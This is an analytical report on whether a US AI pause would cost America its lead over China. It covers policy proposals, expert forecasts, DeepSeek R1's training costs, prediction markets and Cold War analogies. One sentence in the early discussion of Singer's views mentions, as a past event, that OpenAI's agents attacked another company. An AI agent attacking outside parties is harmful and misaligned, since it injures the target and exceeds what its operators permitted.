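Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead over China to gain time to manage the risks. They would first define how much automated AI research is too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it reasons to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and want to avoid policies that put cautious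 countries at a disadvantage.

They do not estimate how their kind of pacing would affect the lead. But their August figures are an eight-month lead that could grow by about seven months without distillation. This suggests that the order of the steps matters, because the extra seven months would take at least seven months to build. A government that expected to need a long pause in 2028 would have to cut off distillation by the end of 2027.

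*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses the preconditions for a US slowdown. The companies would need to agree on what counts as pacing and how to check it, and the government would need to remove legal barriers to coordination and stop any company from breaking the agreement. Leicht warns that almost as much risk would remain if a single major developer refused to take part. An American company that refused would, however, keep the US ahead of China.

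Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics and may not last, because Chinese companies could start to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, the follower may become more cautious as it approaches the level where the leader stopped. A Chinese laboratory whose agents attacked another company, as OpenAI's did, would have its own reason to pause. Such caution would lengthen the catch-up time, but no published scenario includes an estimate of how much.

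The following table compares the analyses.

| Analysis | What the US does | What happens to the lead | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Stops completely | Gone in about a year | Gives no calculation for the year |
| Parrack | Caps research compute | Can last or even grow | How well research can run in parallel |
| ChinaTalk, input limits | Caps compute or automated research | Shrinks but probably survives | A long cap needs China to slow down too |
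| ChinaTalk, release delays | Holds finished models back | Roughly unchanged, perhaps larger | Lost revenue and theft |
| AI Futures Project, on *AI 2027* | Keeps going | 3–6 months through 2028 | Needs the decisive period to come by 2028 |
| Anthropic | Keeps going | 12–24 months, or a few months | Does not derive the months from the policies |
| Fist and colleagues | Moves resources once research crosses a danger threshold | No estimate | Uncertain whether pacing is worth its costs |
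| Leicht and Singer | Paces under agreed checks | No estimate | Needs companies and government to agree |

### The case that any slowdown loses the lead

Opponents of a slowdown have not published a comparable model. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the US would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium but gave no timetable, and David Sacks subtracts the months of slowdown from a lead of six to nine months. Even if China kept its full speed, that method would overstate the loss from a partial slowdown, because a laboratory at 71 per cent of its speed loses about nine days of lead a month. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was the White House's AI czar. If every month of lead matters, selling China more chips would also hurt the US.

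The Brussels Times calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap". It argues that China has good reason not to join because it seems to be narrowing the gap and is adding electricity generation much faster than the US. If China agreed to slow down now, it would limit its own progress just as its advantages were beginning to show. This is a good argument against expecting China to join, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly China would overtake the US, because electricity helps a laboratory only if it has the chips to use it.

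Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, makes the most developed argument, which Thiessen (2026) quotes at length in *The AI danger that matters most?*. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, Thiessen writes, the US could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so if a country falls behind, its rival may improve faster than it can. Brose thinks a lost lead might never be "recoverable". On this view, even a small chance of losing the lead outweighs the benefits of a pause.

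Brose's argument does not show that a brief Chinese lead would be permanent, though he may be right about a large lead in self-improving AI. On Parrack's figures, American research would be 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research if both had equally good models. China would pull further ahead only if its better models made its researchers more than 1.9 times as productive as the Americans. A model one month ahead would be very unlikely to do that, though one a year ahead might. Once overtaken, American laboratories could also borrow from China as followers, which would be easy if Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights.

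The record so far does not show the runaway effect either. If better AI already gave the leader a decisive advantage in building the next model, the US should have pulled steadily away from China. Instead, China's lag stayed at around half a year for most of 2026. Borrowing may have hidden the effect. AI has also only recently begun to do much of the research, so this evidence could soon be out of date.

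Parrack also questions how much the US would lose if China's models caught up with its own. With nine times China's compute, the US could still run roughly nine times as many AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units compared with 0.5, counting China's total as 1). This advantage would matter less if China's models became much better than US ones, since many weaker systems may not be able to do what a stronger one can.

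"Slowdown" sometimes also refers to rules that would hardly slow anyone. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main proposals for light regulation: companies would publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so. These rules would take some staff and computing time but would not stop a training run. Brose's argument applies to them only if one believes that even the smallest burden could lose the lead.

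His argument is strongest against a long pause that begins when AI can almost do AI research by itself. A Chinese laboratory that caught up with the paused US frontier would get automated researchers at the same moment, and might build a large lead before US laboratories finished training another model. A US government that planned to restart only when China caught up would therefore be acting too late.

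## Expert estimates before and after DeepSeek R1

A government that wanted to restart before China caught up would need to know how close China was, and it would probably ask experts. Experts' public estimates of China's lag fell from two or three years in 2023 to three to six months in 2025. The measured lag varied less, staying between four and 14 months on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all the experts were describing how far behind China was while American laboratories kept advancing, so their figures are not estimates of how long China would take to catch up if those laboratories paused.

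### "Years, not months"

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter that asked developers to stop work on more advanced AI for six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the idea "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He was arguing about policy and did not estimate how far China lagged.

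Later events suggest that the US would have kept its lead through the pause. If American laboratories had stopped at the end of March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, they could have resumed at the end of September. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, 14 months after its release, so Chinese laboratories would have had to move more than twice as fast as they did to catch up during the pause. GPT-4 also stayed at the top of that index for about a year, longer than the pause the letter had asked for, and no Chinese model passed it in that time.

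Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans could regulate AI without handing China the lead. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were "at least two or three years behind", and they concluded that the gap was "years, not months". They thought enthusiasm for Chinese models was hiding weak results. For example, WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 only because it combined several models, and Baidu showed only recorded demonstrations when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot. They also expected Chinese progress to slow if innovation slackened elsewhere, because it drew on the leaders' advances. That is the only claim from the 2023 debate described here that directly addresses how fast China would move if the leader slowed down, and nobody has been able to test it.

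Ding also gave a shorter figure that month in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), where he said that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. He thought they lagged partly because commercial targets led them to invest in a new kind of model only after somebody else had shown that it worked. The two figures are compatible because the shorter one measures a completed catch-up with a 2020 model, while the other is an opinion about the distance to the 2023 frontier.

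Schmidt also thought China was "a couple years behind" in October 2023, but he predicted that it would win anyway, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). A year later, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to believe that China was two to two and a half years behind, because Alibaba's Qwen and another new Chinese model rivalled the best American ones. On 18 November 2024 he said the United States was falling behind, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. By then he credited China with plentiful electricity, government subsidies and enough chips.

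Others were still using the older, longer estimates. On 10 January 2025, ten days before DeepSeek released R1, *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) reported that experts put China "as little as 18 months behind". It also said that leading Chinese developers had reached GPT-4's level by mid-2024, about 15 months after its release, and that the Chinese company 01.AI claimed to have trained a competitive model for $3 million.

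### What DeepSeek had built

R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek built it from V3, a more conventional model released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training. The researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of how to reason. It attempted mathematics, programming and logic problems, and the researchers used a set of rules to reward correct answers and reasoning laid out in the required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training.

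R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To address this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It then trained the model on selected answers, including answers to ordinary writing tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

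R1 performed close to the level of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI found that o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. Epoch's analyst thought o1 was slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and six weeks after the full release in December. The analyst compared V3 with American models and estimated that DeepSeek's training methods were about six months behind. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, but he attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

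### The six million dollars

Many people thought R1 cost about $6 million, and some suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true figure. The number comes mainly from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published before R1 came out. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train V3 and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. That total excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report states, and it also excludes salaries.

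Training R1 added little to the cost of training V3. *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the model's development, lists $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1. These add up to $294,000, which brings the total with V3 to about $5.9 million. Before DeepSeek disclosed the details, Epoch AI had guessed that the additional training cost $1 million. It saw no evidence that DeepSeek was understating V3's cost.

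DeepSeek's whole research programme cost much more than its final training runs. If those runs were less than half of its spending on research compute, as Epoch AI found at three other companies, DeepSeek spent at least roughly $12 million on research compute. R1 was therefore weak evidence that a small company with $6 million could match OpenAI.

Arithmetic operations are a better basis than dollars for comparing the two models. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

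6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI first estimated that reinforcement learning added 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to about 4 × 10²⁴. That addition now looks too large, because Epoch AI assumed about 65,000 attempts at each training step and DeepSeek's revised paper gives 512. The total changes little, though, because pre-training used most of the compute.

Epoch AI's "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with relatively little additional compute. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth as much compute as OpenAI. Ordinary progress in methods explains only part of the difference. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and at the usual estimates of three- to sixfold progress a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of two to three in that time. The rest might come from unusually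 good engineering, borrowing from American work, R1 being slightly weaker than o1, or an error in the o1 estimate.

V3's efficiency is easier to establish by comparing it with an open model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and that V3 performed as well or better despite being trained on worse chips. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

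### What R1 showed about the frontier

R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could match a new kind of American model within months, using a training method it understood well enough to publish. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported DeepSeek's statement that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs. Peer reviewers can assess a method but would find it hard to check every document in V3's training data.

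OpenAI had already demonstrated that long reasoning was worth the effort, and R1 only roughly equalled that result, so it did not show that DeepSeek could advance the frontier. In the formula for the time to overtake, R1 is good evidence about c, the follower's speed while catching up, but weak evidence about s, its speed without a leader. R1-Zero suggests that s is above zero, because a laboratory that can improve a model using only automatically checked problems does not need a stronger model to supply every answer.

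### The estimates after R1

The public reacted strongly. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week, and Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, writes that narratives of American AI leadership "collapsed". Specialists were less surprised. SemiAnalysis, which had been writing about DeepSeek for months, called the new attention "obsessive hype". Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024.

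Lennart Heim of RAND made the boldest dated forecast in April 2025, writing in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". One reason was large-scale evasion of export controls. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about three million chip dies for Huawei through an intermediary, and Heim estimated that these would give China as much computing power as a million H100s. He published the forecast partly so that, if Chinese models did catch up for a time, Washington would be less likely to conclude that export controls had failed and give up its advantage in total compute.

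A month later the security company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that Chinese models were three to six months behind. This was mainly a measurement, based on Elo scores, which rank models by the results of head-to-head comparisons. The report also forecast that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, though its models might do better at times or in some sectors. According to a footnote, this forecast assumes that American development can keep its current pace, so it does not apply to a pause.

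David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, gave the same estimate of three to six months that summer, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He offered this opinion in support of light regulation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also put the gap at "months".

Public claims about the US lead next shifted sharply after Kimi K3's release in July 2026. Axios reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Within a day or so of the release, it declared the "commanding lead" gone and quoted an analyst who said that "the entire game has changed". By the end of September, President Trump was claiming a lead of at least a year and perhaps 18 months. Public claims had gone from almost no lead to a year and a half in about ten weeks, while careful measurements of general capability stayed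 at roughly four to seven months.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares each claim with Epoch AI's index where that is possible.

| Date | Source or speaker | Claim | Kind | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt | US leads for five years, then China catches up "extremely quickly" | Forecast | First part right, second too vague |
| April 2023 | Schmidt | A six-month pause would benefit China | Policy argument | Untested |
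| June 2023 | Ding | China matched GPT-3 after 18–24 months | Measurement | Not a forecast |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | Researchers' opinions, used in a policy argument | Too long |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | US is falling behind | Opinion | Wrong |
| January 2025 | Hampton | As little as 18 months behind | Experts' estimate | Too long |
| Early 2025 | Epoch AI | DeepSeek about six months behind | Judgement from model comparisons | About right |
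| April 2025 | Heim | China likely to match US models in 2025 | Forecast | Wrong on a strict reading |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Three to six months behind | Measurement | Slightly short |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | China unlikely to lead lastingly by 2030 | Forecast | Open |
| Summer 2025 | Sacks | Three to six months behind | Opinion, used in a policy argument | Slightly short |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | Gap unlikely to narrow much in two to three years | Forecast | Open |

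Schmidt made the 2017 forecast at the end of the year, after Beijing had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was right about the American lead.

Whether Heim's forecast was right depends on what "match" means. If the best Chinese model had to equal the best American one at the same time, the forecast failed, because China was never less than four months behind on Epoch AI's index in 2025. Heim probably meant "match" in this sense, since he wrote of "temporary model parity". The forecast was right if topping any respectable ranking was enough, but by that standard it had arguably come true before he made it.

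A third reading, the most useful for thinking about a pause, is that by December 2025 China only had to reach the level American models had reached in April. At the average lag of seven months, China's December models would have been about level with American models from May, so the forecast would have been right. On this reading, Heim predicted that China would catch up in eight months or less, although Chinese laboratories had newer American models to learn from during those months.

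The word "likely" makes the forecast even harder to score, because it doesn't give an exact probability. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (one if the event happens, zero if it doesn't), so lower is better. If Heim meant a 70 per cent chance, he would score 0.49 on the strict reading and 0.09 on either of the others. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

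Part of Recorded Future's longer forecast has already come true, because Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding. The part about a lasting lead cannot be settled before 2030.

### Too slow, then too fast

Experts updated too little before R1. In mid-2023, two years was a defensible estimate of the Chinese lag, since the best completed case was GPT-3, which Chinese laboratories had taken 18 to 24 months to match. They then matched GPT-4 in 14 months. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were only six or seven months older. Anyone who followed those three cases would have known by the end of December 2024 that an 18-month estimate was out of date, and R1 should have changed their estimate only a little.

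Schmidt is the exception because he overcorrected before R1 existed. He was right to drop the estimate of two to two and a half years, but no general measurement supported his claim that the United States was falling behind. Jiang's *Can China fund its AI ambitions?* reports that by late 2025 he was doubtful about China again and cited a shortage of funding.

Numerical estimates were more accurate after R1 than before. The later estimates of three to six months were only slightly shorter than Epoch AI's average of seven, while the earlier estimates of two to three years were too long by at least ten months. The overreaction was mostly about the trend. Many people took one impressive release as a sign that the gap was about to close, but it stayed much the same for over a year. Epoch AI's April 2026 forecast was more cautious and quoted Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that the gap might be widening.

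Journalists make such swings worse because they tend to ask about China just after a release, when the lag is shortest. If China set a new record every four months and the lag was five months on each release day, the lag would grow to nine months just before the next release and average seven. An expert who gave the correct lag on release day would understate the average by two months.

### Why speakers disagree

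Some speakers give different estimates because they are measuring different things. In one interview, Sacks said that the US lead in models was three to six months, that Nvidia was about two years ahead of Huawei, and that TSMC was several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent. All three estimates could be correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as America's lead in AI.

Others have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used Chinese competition in their lobbying. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defence companies gave similar warnings to argue for more military AI, and the Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.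 Chinese executives have something to gain too. Liang Wenfeng's complaint about chip bans may be accurate, but he would benefit if Washington lifted them.

None of the estimates in the table comes from a systematic survey of experts, so the table overrepresents people who had a reason to speak in public.

However, a speaker's policy position is a poor guide to how long a lead they will estimate. Toner, Xiao and Ding cited a long Chinese lag to argue that regulation was safe, while Trump cited a long US lead to argue that the United States need not slow down. Sacks opposed restrictions both in 2025, when he put the lead at three to six months, and in 2026, when he put it at six to nine. Schmidt opposed a pause in the same year he thought China was a couple of years behind. A forecaster can learn more by asking what evidence would change a speaker's number. Ding's figure for GPT-3 would change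 if somebody found an earlier Chinese model that performed as well, but it is hard to say what would have changed Trump's estimate of 18 months.

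## Prediction-market questions and how to read them

A bad forecast costs money on a prediction market, unlike in an interview. Contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the best-known markets, pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 12 per cent. Several contracts ask whether a Chinese model will become the best in the world while American laboratories keep developing theirs. Each contract has its own definition of "best".

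### The questions and their prices

Polymarket's most direct question is whether a Chinese company will have the best AI model by 31 December 2026. Traders put the chance at 8 per cent on 18 May, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, which copies the platform's prices and rules. The contract pays out if a Chinese company's model has the highest score on Arena's general text board at any time before the deadline, but a tie for first place does not count.

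Kalshi asks whether a Chinese model will be ranked first before 2027. The price was 12 per cent on 8 June, according to Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*. A tie for first counts only if all the tied models are Chinese.

A second Polymarket question closed on 30 June, and a tie was enough for a Yes, according to Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*. It stood at 2 per cent on 18 May, according to Orrery. It should have resolved No, because State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that no Chinese model had reached first place on Arena's overall board by July. Together, the two Polymarket prices from 18 May put the chance of a Chinese lead at 2 per cent in the first six weeks and about another 6 per cent in the six months after that, so traders did not expect China's chances to improve later in the year.

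Chinese companies had also failed to take the top spot in the 2025 markets. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* lists a last price of 2 cents for Kalshi's contract for that year. Accrue's *Will Z.ai have the top AI model at the end of December* shows that Polymarket's contracts on Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek having the top model at the end of December all finished at zero.

| Question | Price | Amount traded | What counts |
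|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Chinese company best by 31 December 2026 | 8% (18 May) | $25,000 by 13 June | Highest text score at any time, without ties |
| Kalshi, Chinese model first before 2027 | 12% (8 June) | Not given | First alone by rank, or shared only with other Chinese models |
| Polymarket, Chinese model first by 30 June 2026 | 2% (18 May) | $250,000 | Highest score, with ties |
| Kalshi, Chinese model first before 2026 | 2% (last price) | Not given | First alone by rank, or shared only with other Chinese models |
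| Polymarket, Moonshot best on 31 December 2025 | 0% (final) | $388,000 | Highest text score at noon that day |

These prices are weak evidence because few people trade the contracts. Only 195 people had traded Polymarket's December question by 13 June, according to Struct. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. In small markets, the price of an unlikely event can stay too high because traders earn little by correcting it. On 18 May, a trader who thought the true chance was 3 per cent could have bet against China for about 92 cents and expected 97 cents back, a gain of about 5 per cent for tying up money for seven months.

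The 2026 prices in the table also predate Kimi K3's release in July, but later prices for broader questions give a rough upper limit on China's chances. On 14 August Kalshi traders gave Anthropic a 66.2 per cent chance of having the best AI at the end of the year, OpenAI 14.5 per cent and xAI 9.4 per cent, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). That left about 10 per cent for everyone else, including Google. By 13 October Polymarket traders gave Google a 70 per cent chance of having the best model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23 per cent and Meta 3.5 per cent, according to 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). That left at most about 3.5 per cent for all the Chinese companies together.

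### How the rules change the answer

Kimi K3 did not meet Polymarket's condition, because it was never first on Arena's text board. Its win over the leading American models at front-end coding on Arena in July did look like overtaking, and Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

K3 later lost its coding lead as well. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) puts it 14th for front-end development in mid-October. On the text board it was 16th with 1,488 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1,525. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a gap of 37 points means users would prefer Argon's answer to K3's about 55 per cent of the time.

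A model can rank very differently on different leaderboards. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in September on LiveBench, which scores answers to set questions, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In October it ranked 26th on Arena's code leaderboard.

Kalshi's 2025 contract specified "Rank (UB)" instead of score. Arena calculates this rank by counting how many models are better by more than the margin of error, so models that are too close to separate can share first place. On Arena's code board in mid-October, K3 was tenth by score with 1,540 points, give or take seven, and the leader had 1,562, give or take 17. Those ranges overlap, and no other model was clearly better than K3, so K3 would have been joint first by Rank (UB).

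Ranking first alone is much harder than having the highest score. On the October text board, a Chinese model needed 1,526 points to have the highest score, but a model with K3's margin of error would have needed about 1,540 to be clearly ahead of Argon. The thresholds for the two contracts would differ from these because both use scores without style control, Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers. Users tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so without that correction a company can gain places by changing how its model writes.

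Polymarket's contract on which company would have the top AI model at the end of 2025 used style control and was decided by a single check at noon on 31 December. It settled ties in alphabetical order, as Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* explains, so Z.ai would have lost a tie with any American rival.

If a question counts any single day at the top, a lucky result is more likely to decide it. New models have few votes at first, so their scores are less certain. In October, Argon's score had a margin of error of nine points, compared with three for the much older Claude Opus 4.6. State of AI uses a stricter test for its own prediction about China taking the lead, requiring first place on a major general ranking and a result that survives the ranking's routine updates.

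It can also be unclear whether a model counts as Chinese, because anyone can modify a model with published weights. In August K3 was ninth on LiveBench's coding ranking, while a version that the American company Abacus.AI had trained further was fifth, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Kalshi had nine contracts on which company would lead that ranking at the end of the year, but none was for Abacus.AI. If an unlisted company won, all nine would pay nothing. A panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5 per cent.

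These rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, so longer American release delays alone could put a Chinese model first. Kalshi also bars people with important non-public information from trading, so its prices should not reflect what laboratory staff know about unreleased models.

### Questions with a fixed target

A question about whether China will reach a fixed level is a better guide to a paused frontier. In 2025 users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on whether a Chinese model would score above 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath that year. OpenAI had reported that score for its o3 model, and Epoch AI had to verify the Chinese result for it to count. The chance stood at 23 per cent in July 2025, according to Mantic's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math*.

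The closest thing to a forecast of parity with a stopped frontier comes from the forecasting group Sentinel, which gave a 73 per cent chance (range 65 to 80) that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. K3 was 2.7 points short of that in the September data, less than three months of progress at 12 points a year. Sentinel's forecast is therefore more cautious than the trend, though delayed releases and the new chip rule could justify that caution.

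Sentinel's forecasters also gave a much wider range of dates than the trend lines for when an open model would match Mythos. In April their average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. That range is more than four times as wide as scaling01's range for China.

Even a fixed target score can become misleading when the index is revised. Sentinel described a score of 160 as "Fable-level", but Fable 5's score was revised upward, so a Chinese model scoring 161 would satisfy the question and still be behind Fable 5. It is safer for the question to name the model to beat.

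Undefined words in a question are a worse problem. On Metaculus, a site where people make forecasts without betting money, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes in May 2024. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) had resolved Yes that February, only five weeks after opening. The forecasters were right to give these questions chances of 83 and 81 per cent, but China's lag was at its 14-month peak that May, so a "frontier" model could evidently be more than a year behind.

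### What a price says about a pause

Even the fixed-target questions assume that the follower can keep learning from newer American models. Searches for market questions about Chinese AI found none conditional on an American pause, though a small one could exist, since anyone can write a question on Manifold.

Metaculus has conditional questions. *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* asked whether a Chinese firm would have used mainly Chinese chips if it had trained a frontier model before 2027. In November 2024, its 22 forecasters gave a median of 53.8 per cent. Alongside dschwarz and will_aldred's question, Metaculus listed one on whether at least three frontier laboratories would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026, which forecasters gave 4 per cent. A similar commitment could serve as the condition in a question about China.

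An ordinary price combines the possibility of a pause with the possibility that there isn't one:

price = q × A + (1 − q) × B

Here q is the chance of a pause, A is the chance that China takes first place if there is one, and B is its chance if there isn't. Kalshi's 12 per cent is consistent with very different beliefs about a pause:

| Chance of a pause | Chance of Chinese first place with a pause | Chance without a pause | Price |
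|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 100% | 7.4% | 12% |

The price alone is not enough to work out A. The deadline is also a problem, because a pause starting in October would leave China less than three months to catch up by the end of the year.

A conditional market, which refunds traders if no pause happens, would estimate A directly. Dividing the price of "a pause happens and China takes first place" by the price of "a pause happens" would also give an estimate. If those prices were 3 cents and 10 cents, the estimate would be 30 per cent. But small pricing errors matter when a pause is unlikely. If the first price could be off by one cent in either direction, A could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent.

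Even an accurate conditional price would not show how much difference a pause makes, because pauses do not happen at random. Amodei says American companies can slow only as far as their lead allows, so a pause is more likely when the lead is large.

Suppose the American lead is equally likely to be large or small. The US pauses in 20 per cent of cases if the lead is large and in 5 per cent if it is small. The next table gives China's chance of taking first place within a year.

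| American lead | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 20% | 5% |
| Small | 80% | 15% |

Four out of five pauses happen when the US lead is large, so a conditional market would price China's chance of being first at 32 per cent if the US pauses and about 10 per cent if it doesn't. The pause would seem to raise China's chance by 22 percentage points. But China's chance would average 50 per cent if the US paused whatever its lead and 10 per cent if it never paused, so the real effect is 40 points.

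The error could also go the other way. The US might be more likely to pause after hackers had stolen an American model, and the theft would help China with or without a pause. The conditional price can be used as it is to forecast what will happen if a pause comes, but not by a government deciding whether to pause.

### A question that could resolve cleanly

The following question would avoid most of these problems:

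> If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all stopped training more capable models on some day in 2027, and none resumes for at least 60 days, will a Chinese company, within 12 months of that day, release a model that scores at least two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model any of the five had released by then?

It would need these rules:

| Term | Rule |
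|---|---|
| Trigger | A US government agency, or independent evaluators inside each company, must publicly confirm the stop by 31 March 2028. Otherwise all traders get their money back. |
| Start date | The clock starts on the first day when all five have stopped, even if the public learns of it later. |
| Target | The target is a named model, whose score may change between editions. |
| Measurement | Both scores come from the first edition that includes the Chinese model and appears at least 30 days after its release. |
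| Chinese company | The company has its headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong and did the pre-training itself. |
| Missing data | If Epoch AI stops publishing the index before the question resolves, all traders get their money back. |

Two points is roughly the margin of error on K3's preliminary score, so a smaller lead could easily be noise. The 60-day minimum excludes short interruptions such as OpenAI's two-week pause. It also excludes Anthropic's delay if that lasts only the announced minimum of six weeks.

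The question should not require the pause to last the full 12 months. If the Americans resumed early because China was catching up, that rule would cancel the question, and the remaining cases would make China look slower than it was. The shorter minimum means the answer covers pauses of different lengths, so a second market should forecast when the Americans will resume.

The trigger would be the hardest part to verify. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, but a company would have to let them report publicly that training had stopped. OpenAI has also suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text. If perplexity stopped falling, that would support a claim that pre-training had stopped, but this measure could miss improvements from reinforcement learning.

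Separate markets for starting gaps above and below eight ECI points would reduce the selection problem, because traders would no longer have to guess how large the lead was when the pause began. Adding versions with six- and 24-month deadlines would show how the chance of overtaking grows over time. If the six-, 12- and 24-month versions traded at 20, 55 and 80 per cent, the median time to overtake would be about 11 months, with a 20 per cent chance that China took more than two years or never overtook.

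## How earlier forecasts of rivals catching up turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about a long American AI pause, because there hasn't been one. But during the Cold War, US officials often forecast how soon a rival would match an American weapon, and the government has since declassified many of their estimates. Officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. Seven weeks before the first Chinese test, they judged that it would not happen that year. Around 1960 they made the opposite mistake and expected the Soviet Union to deploy at least 35 times as many long-range missiles as it did.

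### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, gave three different forecasts in the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power with "no particular ideas" would take five to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that 20 was more likely. He thought Soviet industry was too backward to build a bomb sooner. According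 to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

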